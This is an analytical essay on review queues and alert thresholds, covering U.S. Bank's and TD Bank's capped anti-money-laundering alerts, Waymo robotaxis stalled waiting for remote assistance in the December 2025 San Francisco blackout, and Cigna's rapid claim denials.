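Banks in the United States must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect a crime, or if the transaction looks odd and they can find no reasonable explanation. Staff cannot look at every payment, so software scans them and raises an *alert* on the unusual ones. An investigator reviews the alert and either closes it or files a *suspicious activity report* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Until then, the alert is an undecided outcome. The software scans payments only after they have gone through, so the money has already moved when the alert enters this holding state, and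 the account usually stays open.

### A fixed number of alerts

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, limited its alerts from at least 2009 until 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes the software. One part, Queries, consisted of 22 rules. Another part, Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account, and raised alerts on the highest totals. The system was mostly rule-based, so the case is evidence about how managers treat a review queue more than about AI.

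On the vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped the six Queries that raised the most alerts.

A cap works like an alert threshold that moves with the number of high-scoring accounts. Suppose the cap is 500 and exactly 500 accounts score above 80 this month. Next month the bank takes over a competitor, and 1,000 accounts score above 80. The bank still reviews only 500, so the threshold rises to perhaps 88. An account that scores 85 in both months gets a review in the first but not the second, though nobody has decided that 85 is safe. Unlike the queue-aware rules, which also refer fewer cases under load, a fixed cap doesn't account for the harm of a missed case.

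U.S. Bank had 25 to 30 investigators for most of the period. One employee said the number of Query alerts they worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In December 2009, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". He forecast 47% more alerts and 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, and a few months later he asked to discuss hiring. According to FinCEN, the chief compliance officer instead limited monitoring to what the existing staff could handle.

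The bank also had a 90-day rule, under which Queries raised no new alert on an account that had already had one in the past 90 days. This presumably saved investigators from reviewing the same activity twice. But the rule applied even if the earlier alert had led to a report, so Queries could raise no new alerts for three months on a customer the bank had just reported to the government. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

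Even when the software raised an alert, the bank often did not examine it. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that over 57,000 customers had triggered an alert and that the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them for suspicious activity. Some of the 57,000 may be duplicates, but even if half were, the bank examined fewer than 0.4% of the customers.

People without an account could send money through Western Union at U.S. Bank's branches, and the software did not monitor these transfers. Branch employees filled in referral forms when a transfer worried them, but the anti-money-laundering department did not investigate the forms until June 2013. A consultant later estimated that the forms from June 2009 to December 2011 alone should have led to about 77 reports.

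### Testing just below the line

From 2007 to April 2012, U.S. Bank ran below-threshold tests on its Queries and counted how many of the sampled cases led to a suspicious activity report.

The bank can't answer the same question from the share of ordinary alerts that lead to a report, because deciding whether to move the line requires knowing the yield close to it. Suppose a bank reviews 400 alerts with scores above 90, and half lead to a report. It also reviews 100 alerts with scores between 80 and 90, and 5 lead to a report. The overall yield is 41%, but the yield near the line is only 5%, so the overall figure could overstate how many reports the bank would get by reviewing more alerts.

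In November 2011, U.S. Bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the previous year had led to a report. The Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%, perhaps because the rate differed between Queries. At these rates, two or three more reviews would typically have produced another report.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank kept the caps and stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concludes that the bank stopped because the tests kept revealing a problem it was not fixing. A 2009 memo had already noted that a regulator could use the results to argue for more reviews. Selective feedback is usually a side effect of reviewing only some cases, but here the bank had a remedy in the tests and chose to end them.

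Other reviews of the unexamined alerts found lower yields. The last two percentages are calculated from the published counts. The last row assumes that a higher cap would have produced 500 more alerts every month.

| What was reviewed | Outcome | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Samples just below the Query limits, year to November 2011 | Reports filed | 50% on average |
| 68 accounts below the Query limits, 2013 | 26 had no reasonable explanation | 38% |
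| 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit | 21 had no reasonable explanation | 22% |
| 24,179 alerts from later reviews of old transactions | 2,121 reports filed | 9% |
| About 16,500 extra Security Blanket alerts, April 2006 to December 2008 | 561 reports, by a consultant's estimate | 3% |

The rows measure somewhat different things. The two samples of accounts are small, so the 38% could easily be anywhere from 28% to 50%, and an account without a reasonable explanation may not have led to a report. The 24,179 alerts also included Western Union transfers and high-risk customers, and many probably came from well below the old limits.

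These differences matter for judging the bank. At a yield of 3%, investigators need about 29 reviews for each report, and a bank might reasonably argue that their time is better spent elsewhere. At 50%, they need about two, and that argument is weak. The 50% figure also comes from the bank's own staff and covers the first alerts that a slightly higher cap would have let through.

A report records only a suspicion, though, and an investigator who wants to protect herself may report anything she cannot explain. These figures therefore don't show how many of the customers were criminals.

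### What the caps saved

After a settlement with its regulator in 2015, U.S. Bank re-examined old transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, on more than $318 million of suspicious activity, to the suppression of alerts. Of these, 987 came from periods between July 2012 and June 2014, when caps on alerts were in force. The other 541 came from September 2015 to February 2016, after the bank had lifted the caps, so 987 is the safer estimate of how many late reports the caps caused. It is also an undercount, because the bank re-examined only a few six-month periods.

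The bank probably saved little. As a rough estimate, if an investigator clears ten alerts a day and costs $150,000 a year, reviewing 24,179 alerts in six months would take about 19 more investigators, who would cost roughly $15 million over five years.

FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set one of $75 million, and the bank's parent company forfeited $528 million to the Department of Justice. These amounts overlap, and Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* puts the total at more than $613 million. The penalties also covered other failings, but on these numbers the caps would have made financial sense only if the chance of getting caught was below about 2.5%.

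For the managers, though, the saving helped each year's budget, while the penalties came years later and fell on the company. The invented manager in the theory section is in the same position, bearing only a fifth of the harm from a missed error. FinCEN partly changed this in 2020 by fining the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. FinCEN says that two subordinates had told him the caps made the system inadequate, and that regulators had warned the bank several times.

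### Memos that a researcher would never see

In 2013, U.S. Bank employees prepared slides warning the chief executive that the alert caps could lead to missed reports and fines. The chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps and added good news about the programme. In a memo that year, the officer running the programme described it as an effort to fool the regulator with "smoke and mirrors". When the bank hired new managers for the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about its monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them.

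The documents also show an internal check becoming a formality. The OCC had recommended that an independent person validate the monitoring software. The employee who managed the software wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it. He told the colleague that an outside review would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that "you are sufficient" until a regulator forced the bank to commission one.

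Regulators bring enforcement actions in the worst cases, and nobody has counted how many banks cap their alerts or how many do so after careful testing. But FinCEN had taken public action against banks other than U.S. Bank for the same practice.

These documents also give the government's account, which a settlement leaves untested in court. The government's figures differ slightly between documents. FinCEN counts 30 investigators in 2012 and the Department of Justice counts 32. The complaint puts the number of alerts suppressed by the 90-day rule at "as many as 6,000" rather than 6,888. U.S. Bank did admit to a set of facts in its settlement. In a later and larger case, TD Bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

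### A backlog can be counted

A bank with too few investigators can also leave the threshold alone and let the queue grow. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive each month and investigators can clear 8,000. After a year, the backlog is 24,000 alerts and a new alert waits three months. The bank could avoid this backlog by raising the threshold until only 8,000 alerts arrive each month. But if 5% of the other 2,000 would have led to a report, the bank would never file 100 reports a month that it would have filed late with the backlog.

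A backlog looks worse than suppressed alerts because managers can chart its size and age, and regulators can ask for those figures. Suppressed alerts don't show up on a chart unless somebody tests below the threshold. A bank that judges its monitoring team by the backlog therefore gives the team a reason to suppress alerts, which is more harmful.

New York's financial regulator penalised the payments company Block over a backlog of unreviewed alerts. At Cash App, Block's payment service, the backlog rose from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to the regulator's findings quoted by BankersOnline. The regulator found that this was partly because Block failed to predict how customer growth would affect alerts and staffing. If the rise took two years, about 200 more alerts arrived each day than investigators cleared. Willkie (2025), a law firm, reports that Block filed some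 suspicious activity reports more than a year after the alert. Block agreed to pay $40 million, according to Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025). Reports filed that late are of limited use for stopping a crime, but the alerts still existed and staff could eventually review them.

An organization can see a backlog and still not deal with it. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018. From 2016 to 2019, the bank's boards received reports that marked the investigation queues red. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The queue returned to green only in 2020,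 after the bank hired more staff and paid overtime.

Clearing the alerts then overloaded the next stage. Investigators found more customers whose accounts the bank wanted to close, and closure requests rose by 62.5% in early 2019. Until about the summer of that year, a single employee reviewed all requests for retail accounts. TD Bank had no process for restricting accounts awaiting closure, so customers kept using them as before. Between 2018 and 2021, customers in this queue received more than $5 billion. One brokerage firm, which had moved over $200 million in suspicious foreign transactions, kept its accounts for about nine months after investigators asked to close them.

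Hiring a second reviewer for closures would have helped, and so would a safer holding state. If the bank had frozen outgoing transfers or set a low limit on accounts awaiting closure, the delay would have mattered much less.

### Only changes that reduce alerts

TD Bank also limited its alerts, but without a formal cap. In 2018, its auditors found that the monitoring rules did not cover every country the bank itself considered high-risk. Senior managers then approved only changes that would leave the number of alerts the same or reduce false alarms. Staff could therefore take a country off the monitoring list when it became safer but could not add one that had become more dangerous. A later review of cash machine withdrawals found that adding all the high-risk countries would increase monthly alerts by more than 250%. Staff recommended updating the list while changing another setting to hold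 the number down.

If managers accept every change that reduces alerts and reject every change that increases them, the system can only become less sensitive. Each decision may still look reasonable, since nobody wants more false alarms.

Temporary measures had the same effect. In 2011, managers paused a rule for detecting large cash deposits in business accounts, and it stayed off for at least ten years. FinCEN says the rule would have raised over 150 alerts on one group of customers who claimed to deal in precious metals. If every pause had expired after a year, someone would have had to renew it annually to keep the rule off.

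Thresholds can also be so high that a rule rarely raises an alert. TD Bank monitored Zelle, a service for small payments between individuals, with a rule designed for wire transfers. The rule raised an alert when a customer received at least $10,000 in five business days, but Zelle limited transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. TD Bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from the rule. Even so, it cited the rule to a regulator as an example of how it monitored Zelle.

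Below-threshold testing would have caught some of this, but not the largest gap. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that 92% of the bank's transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Below-threshold testing covers only payments that the software has scored, so an organisation also needs to sample cases that never enter its system. When TD Bank compared its old software with a planned replacement in 2023, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the additional alerts.

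TD Bank's staff also discouraged referrals from employees. Branch employees reported two associates of a man who was laundering hundreds of millions of dollars through several banks. A manager told the employees that they did not need to send further reports on the associates for six months because an investigation was already under way. This instruction resembled U.S. Bank's 90-day rule, but it applied to reports from employees. It also led some branch employees to conclude that the bank had found the activity acceptable.

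The incentives came from senior management. The head of the US programme and the global head both listed keeping the programme's costs flat as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. TD Bank's fines were far larger than U.S. Bank's, totalling $3.1 billion across all agencies, including $1.3 billion from FinCEN, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024).

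### When a bank may raise a threshold

Banks can fairly reply that most alerts are false and that a rule that mainly wastes investigators' time should change. When U.S. Bank reviewed 24,179 alerts under pressure from its regulator, about 91% led to no report. Investigators who spend their days closing pointless alerts also have less time for the serious ones, and they may come to expect to find nothing.

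FinCEN does not object to banks adjusting their rules, which they call *tuning*, but it faults TD Bank's early tuning for concentrating on false alarms and paying little attention to missed crime. According to the consent order, tuning should in theory examine both.

A bank that wants to raise a threshold from 70 to 80 should first review a random sample of alerts between those scores. If 300 reviews lead to no reports, probably fewer than 1% of alerts in that band would lead to one. That is good evidence for the change, but if the band holds 5,000 alerts a month, the bank could still miss as many as 50 reports a month. It should record that number, have somebody outside the monitoring team approve it, and keep sampling the band afterwards in case criminals change their habits.

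The same test can show whether a bank's stated reason for raising a threshold is an excuse. A bank that raises it because alerts in the band are worthless should be willing to do so even with investigators to spare. If it would lower the threshold again once it could hire more people, the real reason is a lack of staff. The bank may have no better choice in the short run, but it should acknowledge the shortage and set a date for hiring.

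### What the rules say about staffing and thresholds

New York proposed prohibiting banks from setting alert thresholds to match their staffing, but did not adopt the ban. The proposed text of the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, known as Part 504, would have barred institutions from changing their monitoring programmes to avoid filing reports, or because they lacked the resources to review the alerts. The proposal, announced in December 2015, would also have exposed chief compliance officers to criminal liability, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2016).

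The final version dropped that ban. Instead, an institution that finds that part of its programme needs material improvement must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and keep the documents ready for inspection. The final version also removed the threat of criminal penalties for an incorrect certificate. Each year, the board or a senior officer must confirm that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies.

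The ban would have been hard to enforce because it concerned the reason for a change, and a bank can nearly always describe a higher threshold as a way to reduce false alarms. It also covered only changes, so a regulator could have used it against a cut from 1,500 alerts a month to 500, but perhaps not against a cap that had been there from the start. The final rule does require institutions to fund the programme, employ qualified people, explain their thresholds in writing and keep checking whether the thresholds are still relevant. It applies to banks and money transmitters that New York charters or licenses, so it doesn't cover a national bank such as U.S. Bank.

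Federal guidance on testing such software has loosened. In 2025, the OCC clarified that its guidance does not require small community banks to validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their main 2011 guidance on models. They also withdrew a 2021 statement about anti-money-laundering models, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that nothing specific replaced it.

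The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends that banks compare a model's output with actual outcomes and monitor the model as conditions change. But it excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. U.S. Bank's Queries might well fall outside the guidance, although the caps hid the most in that part of the system. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls themselves. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

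The agencies can still act against violations of the law. The penalties against U.S. Bank and TD Bank rested on the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires an effective programme and timely reports. FinCEN is also revising the programme rules, and its April proposal (FinCEN, 2026) covers eleven kinds of financial business, from banks to casinos. The kind of evidence that U.S. Bank stopped collecting in 2012 would be the most useful to a bank that wants to defend its thresholds.

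## Robotaxi filings: vehicles waiting for remote confirmation

Unlike a bank alert, which can wait for months without getting in anyone's way, a driverless taxi waiting for a person's answer may be stopped in the middle of a junction. This happened to Waymo's taxis in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. Most of the evidence comes from what Waymo and the city told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service. Neither is neutral, since Waymo wants to expand and the city wants more influence over driverless cars than state law gives it.

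### How a car asks for help

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can send questions to human agents through a service called *remote assistance*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents answer specific requests but do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. The car's software may use or reject an agent's answer. Messages typically take a quarter of a second or less each way, so a car that stands still for minutes is probably waiting for a free agent.

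When a traffic signal has no power, the car treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and cross in order of arrival. Sometimes it also asks a remote agent to confirm it is safe to go. In its answers to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) says the car then waits for a response, which usually comes soon. The request is a referral, and waiting at the junction is the holding state. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* dates this confirmation rule to the company's early deployment and says it worked well in smaller outages.

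### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The table combines Waymo's timeline with the one in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Some signals are dark, but the cars cope | Waymo |
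| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car on the way | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
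| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of driverless cars in the way than at any other time | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of them ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. In a summary of a later hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described the 1,593 stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars in the area.

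Waymo cautions that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, because the cars were stuck in traffic or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. But if that vehicle was another Waymo car waiting for an agent, the referral queue still caused the stop. The count also leaves out waits shorter than two minutes.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several driverless cars, and seven described Waymo cars blocking public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

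The comparison with the previous Saturday is rough. 911 calls were about 40% above average that day, so people may have been reporting more of everything, though that could hardly explain a sevenfold rise. The count of 42 is probably too low, because busy staff put other work before record-keeping and the agency left out complaints that named no location.

### Where the two accounts differ

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. The city's records show a car in firefighters' way at 2:20 pm and calls to the hotline starting at about 3 pm, two hours before the surge in Waymo's timeline. A few early cases could be minor for the fleet as a whole but serious for the crews involved.

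Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move themselves, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city's figure seems more reliable because its crews moved the cars.

Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking on driverless taxis, whereas the city wants disaster planning to be an early priority in that rulemaking. Waymo's main figure, 96%, measures whether cars eventually got moving again, so it would include a car that held up an ambulance for ten minutes before driving off.

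### Why staffing for an ordinary day failed

The queue arithmetic at the start assumed that cases arrive independently. A power cut makes many cars uncertain at once, so their referrals are *correlated*.

Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars and each needs a remote agent 1% of the time. If the requests are independent, the cars occupy 30 agents on average and hardly ever more than 50, so a company with 70 agents on duty looks overstaffed. Then a blackout affects 800 of the cars, and each of those needs an agent 20% of the time. Those cars now occupy 160 agents and the other 2,200 still occupy 22, for a total of 182, more than twice as many as the company has. The company would have seen no sign of this shortage in its ordinary records.

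Waymo's real staffing figures are close to those in the example. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a 2 March hearing before the city's supervisors, says that the company employs 70 remote operators. But 70 is the number on duty, and keeping that many working around the clock would take about 300 full-time staff. The figure also dates from two months after the outage and includes a team that handles crashes and emergencies.

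At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on agents in the Philippines, where Waymo has two of its four centres, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's representative replied that location made no difference that night. That is plausible for the queue, since its length depends on how many agents there are and how fast they work. Distant centres also have an advantage in a local disaster, which is unlikely to cut off their power.

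Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But software and staffing are hard to separate here, because the cars were designed to send separate requests even when they faced the same problem, and there were enough agents only as long as that didn't happen.

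### A holding state that makes the queue longer

Unlike the waiting cases in most of the earlier examples, a waiting Waymo car can create new ones, because it blocks the road and cars stuck behind it may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

This makes queue order unusually important. If five cars are stopped in a line and agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may tell the fourth car to proceed while the first is still waiting, so none of them can move. Agents should free the front car first, but a car blocking an ambulance should take priority over all others. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests work poorly when there are too many, which can make delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would. He was speculating about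 Waymo, but the company told the March hearing that it had since created a triage system.

It would also help if cars waited in a safer place. According to Smith, a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as fully capable of handling its own failures. Several companies told US Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach an agent in time (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). On 20 December, some cars stayed at the junction instead. Pulling over isn't always possible there, but a car could cross first, or stop at the kerb before requesting confirmation.

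The emergency hotline was meant to bypass the queue, but it backed up during the same hours. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for both delays. A bypass is of little use if the same event overloads both it and the main queue. Eventually, Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the company's executives directly. A milder incident occurred in the city in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

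### Surge alarms and overflow rules

Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. An early alarm helps because a backlog takes time to clear even after the surge ends. Suppose agents can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive. After 55 minutes, about the time between the surge and the suspension of service, 275 cars are waiting and a new request takes almost half an hour to reach an agent. If arrivals then fall to 5 a minute, the backlog takes another 55 minutes to clear. If the company instead cuts arrivals to 5 a minute after the first 5 minutes, 25 cars are waiting and the backlog clears in another 5 minutes.

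But an alarm only helps if somebody acts on it. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo did not cancel trips at once in December because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. With an overflow rule, the company would decide in advance when to restrict service. For example, it could stop sending empty cars into the area if the average wait for remote confirmation exceeds two minutes, and stop accepting new rides there if it exceeds five. Each car also needs a rule for when its request goes unanswered, such as moving to the kerb after one minute.

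Suspending the service does not clear the streets immediately either. The cars still have to park or drive back to a depot, possibly past more dark signals, which may be one reason the city's reports peaked after 6 pm. Power cuts had also hit some of Waymo's own facilities that afternoon, so a plan to send every car to a depot should include a backup location.

An alarm that counts only requests about dead signals may also miss the next problem that affects many cars at once. Heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 left dozens of Waymo cars stranded, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). It isn't clear whether remote assistance was overloaded that night. The mayor cites reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews did not work as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's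 *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). An alarm based on the total backlog or the number of stationary cars would cover more kinds of trouble.

### Is it safe to ask less often?

Waymo's other fix is to mark an area as having a power outage, so that cars there need less help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes its product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that cars that meet dark traffic signals in a regionwide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This lowers the referral rate, just as the banks lowered theirs by suppressing alerts to match their staffing levels.

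Unlike the banks, Waymo is giving its system new information. Suppose that on an ordinary day, one signal in 1,000 is dead, and the car fails to see the light of a working signal once in 2,000 times. If the car sees no light, the chance that the signal is dead is only 67%, so it makes sense to ask a person. In an area where 80% of signals are dead, the chance is over 99.9%, so asking wastes an agent's time.

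But the agent may also be judging whether it is safe to cross, which is harder. The car can't determine from the blackout alone whether the driver on the left will stop, or what a police officer directing traffic wants it to do. Waymo describes the request as a check that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed", so the repair may remove some checks that were still useful.

The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they appear. Even if none of them led to a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as one in about 2,300 crossings, or three crashes on another such night. Some of the cars presumably crossed with an agent's confirmation, and those that didn't request it probably faced easier junctions, whereas the new rule affects exactly the junctions where a car would have requested confirmation.

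Waymo's logs may already contain better evidence. If agents had almost always answered "go" to past requests at dark signals, the company would lose little by dropping such requests. If they had told the car to wait once in every 50 requests, dropping 1,000 requests would allow about 20 crossings that an agent would have stopped. Agents are sometimes wrong, so the company would need to check a sample of their answers against the recordings. Senator Markey's report cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

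Waymo could also continue below-threshold testing after the change, without the time pressure. The cars could record each moment when they would have requested confirmation under the old rule, and agents could review a random sample the next day, when they are not busy. Waymo should compare the results with near misses, such as sudden braking by the car or by others around it, because crashes are too rare to give an early warning.

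Waymo says it is refining the old rule "to match our current scale", which suggests that the number of requests was part of the motive. The change may still be justified, because fewer unnecessary requests leave agents free to help the cars that need it. In a blackout, this could easily prevent more harm than the lost checks would.

### What regulators have done

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that since 1 July, companies have had to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds, and whoever answers must know the car's situation. The DMV can now also shrink a company's fleet or area of operation; before, it could only suspend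 or revoke the permit. The 30-second rule will be hard to meet on the nights when it matters most unless companies keep hotline staff separate from the agents who answer the cars' requests.

A California bill, SB 1246, proposed limiting how long a waiting car could obstruct the road. According to a California Legislature summary, a company would have to move the car within 5 minutes if it could drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed towing or on-site staff. Such a limit protects other road users, but it also gives companies another reason to let cars proceed without asking for confirmation.

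The CPUC kept the outage largely separate from its decision on Waymo's expansion. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved service in more of Northern and Southern California on 14 August. Staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and found the answer responsive. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the San Francisco outage, but staff ruled its objections outside the scope of the review. The commission is considering further safety and reporting rules in a separate proceeding.

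*Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. In a letter that Holland & Knight (2026) dates to 8 July, the agency called on companies to fix the problem immediately. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards on the subject, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026). The DMV took its most drastic step in November, when it ordered Waymo off California's freeways, but the order followed problems in construction zones rather than the outage, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

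### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo was reluctant to release even the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative declined to give the figure at a CPUC conference on 9 January. The company published it three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

Waymo still hasn't said how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited for answers or where they stopped. At the March hearing, it also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. The 1,593 stops total 53 hours if each lasted the minimum of two minutes, but 266 hours if they averaged ten minutes. The CPUC receives more detailed reports on stops, but the city cannot see them because Waymo claims confidentiality.

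Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to answer. That number would show how close a company's remote staff are to their limit on an ordinary day, and so how large a surge they could handle.

The DMV's new rules will fill only part of this gap. Companies must now report how long a car was immobilised and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but only if it stopped in an active traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away. They don't have to report a car that waits 20 minutes for an agent and then drives on. More than 96% of the stops on 20 December ended with the car driving on.

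## Investigations of human review in insurance, social media and policing

Waymo's cars blocked junctions because remote agents answered too slowly. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, seem to have decided cases without taking the time to consider them. The evidence comes mainly from journalists who obtained internal records, and Cigna disputes much of what they wrote.

### Cigna: about a second per claim

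For about 50 cheap tests and treatments, Cigna's software compares the treatment and diagnosis on a doctor's bill. If the two match under Cigna's rules, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a *medical director*, a doctor Cigna employs to decide whether the treatment was medically necessary. Cigna calls this process PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis", and says it is simple sorting technology without any AI.

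In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told them that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna also describes batches of up to 50, but says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

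The count comes from an internal spreadsheet that lists medical directors and the number of PxDx cases each handled. Former Cigna doctors said all of these cases were denials. Three doctors handled about 264,000 of them, including 121,000 handled by Cheryl Dopke.

The origin of the 1.2 seconds is less clear. ProPublica attributes it to company documents but gives no calculation. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes dashboards from January and February 2022 that listed a "handle time" for each type of task. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, while a former medical director said it was the most they were supposed to take. If the 1.2 seconds is a handle time, the individual denials may never have been timed. Cigna also said the leaked copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but would not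 say how.

The case counts alone are still damaging. Two months contain about 340 working hours, so Dopke would have had ten seconds for each of these claims if she had worked on nothing else. If Cigna's doctors had given each of the 300,000 claims four minutes, the handle time for approving a treatment in advance, they would have needed 20,000 hours. That is full-time work for about 60 doctors for the two months, and Cigna shared the dashboard with just over 70 doctors.

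### Why nobody opened the file

A normal denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. Paying every claim for a cheap test was therefore cheaper than reviewing them, and Cigna did so until it built PxDx. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to PxDx a nerve test that it was paying for without review. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. A normal review would have used up that saving, so the plan saved money only if doctors spent almost no time on each case.

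Nobody had examined these claims before the change either, but Cigna had paid them by default, including some for unnecessary tests. The change made denial the default, which shifted the cost of errors to patients, some of whom would now pay for necessary tests.

Cigna replies that the patient has already had the treatment, that a doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected diagnosis, and that providers in its network should not bill the patient for a denied service. It says savings go to its clients, such as employers. It also says the software automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims and that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all its claims.

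These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, about five million claims went through PxDx in those two months, which is plausible for an insurer with 18 million members. But the 94% covers only claims that no doctor had to see. To judge the doctors, an outsider would need their override rate, the share of mismatched claims that they decided to pay. Cigna has not given this rate in its replies. A rate near zero would suggest that the doctors were approving the software's output automatically, unless the matching rules were almost perfect.

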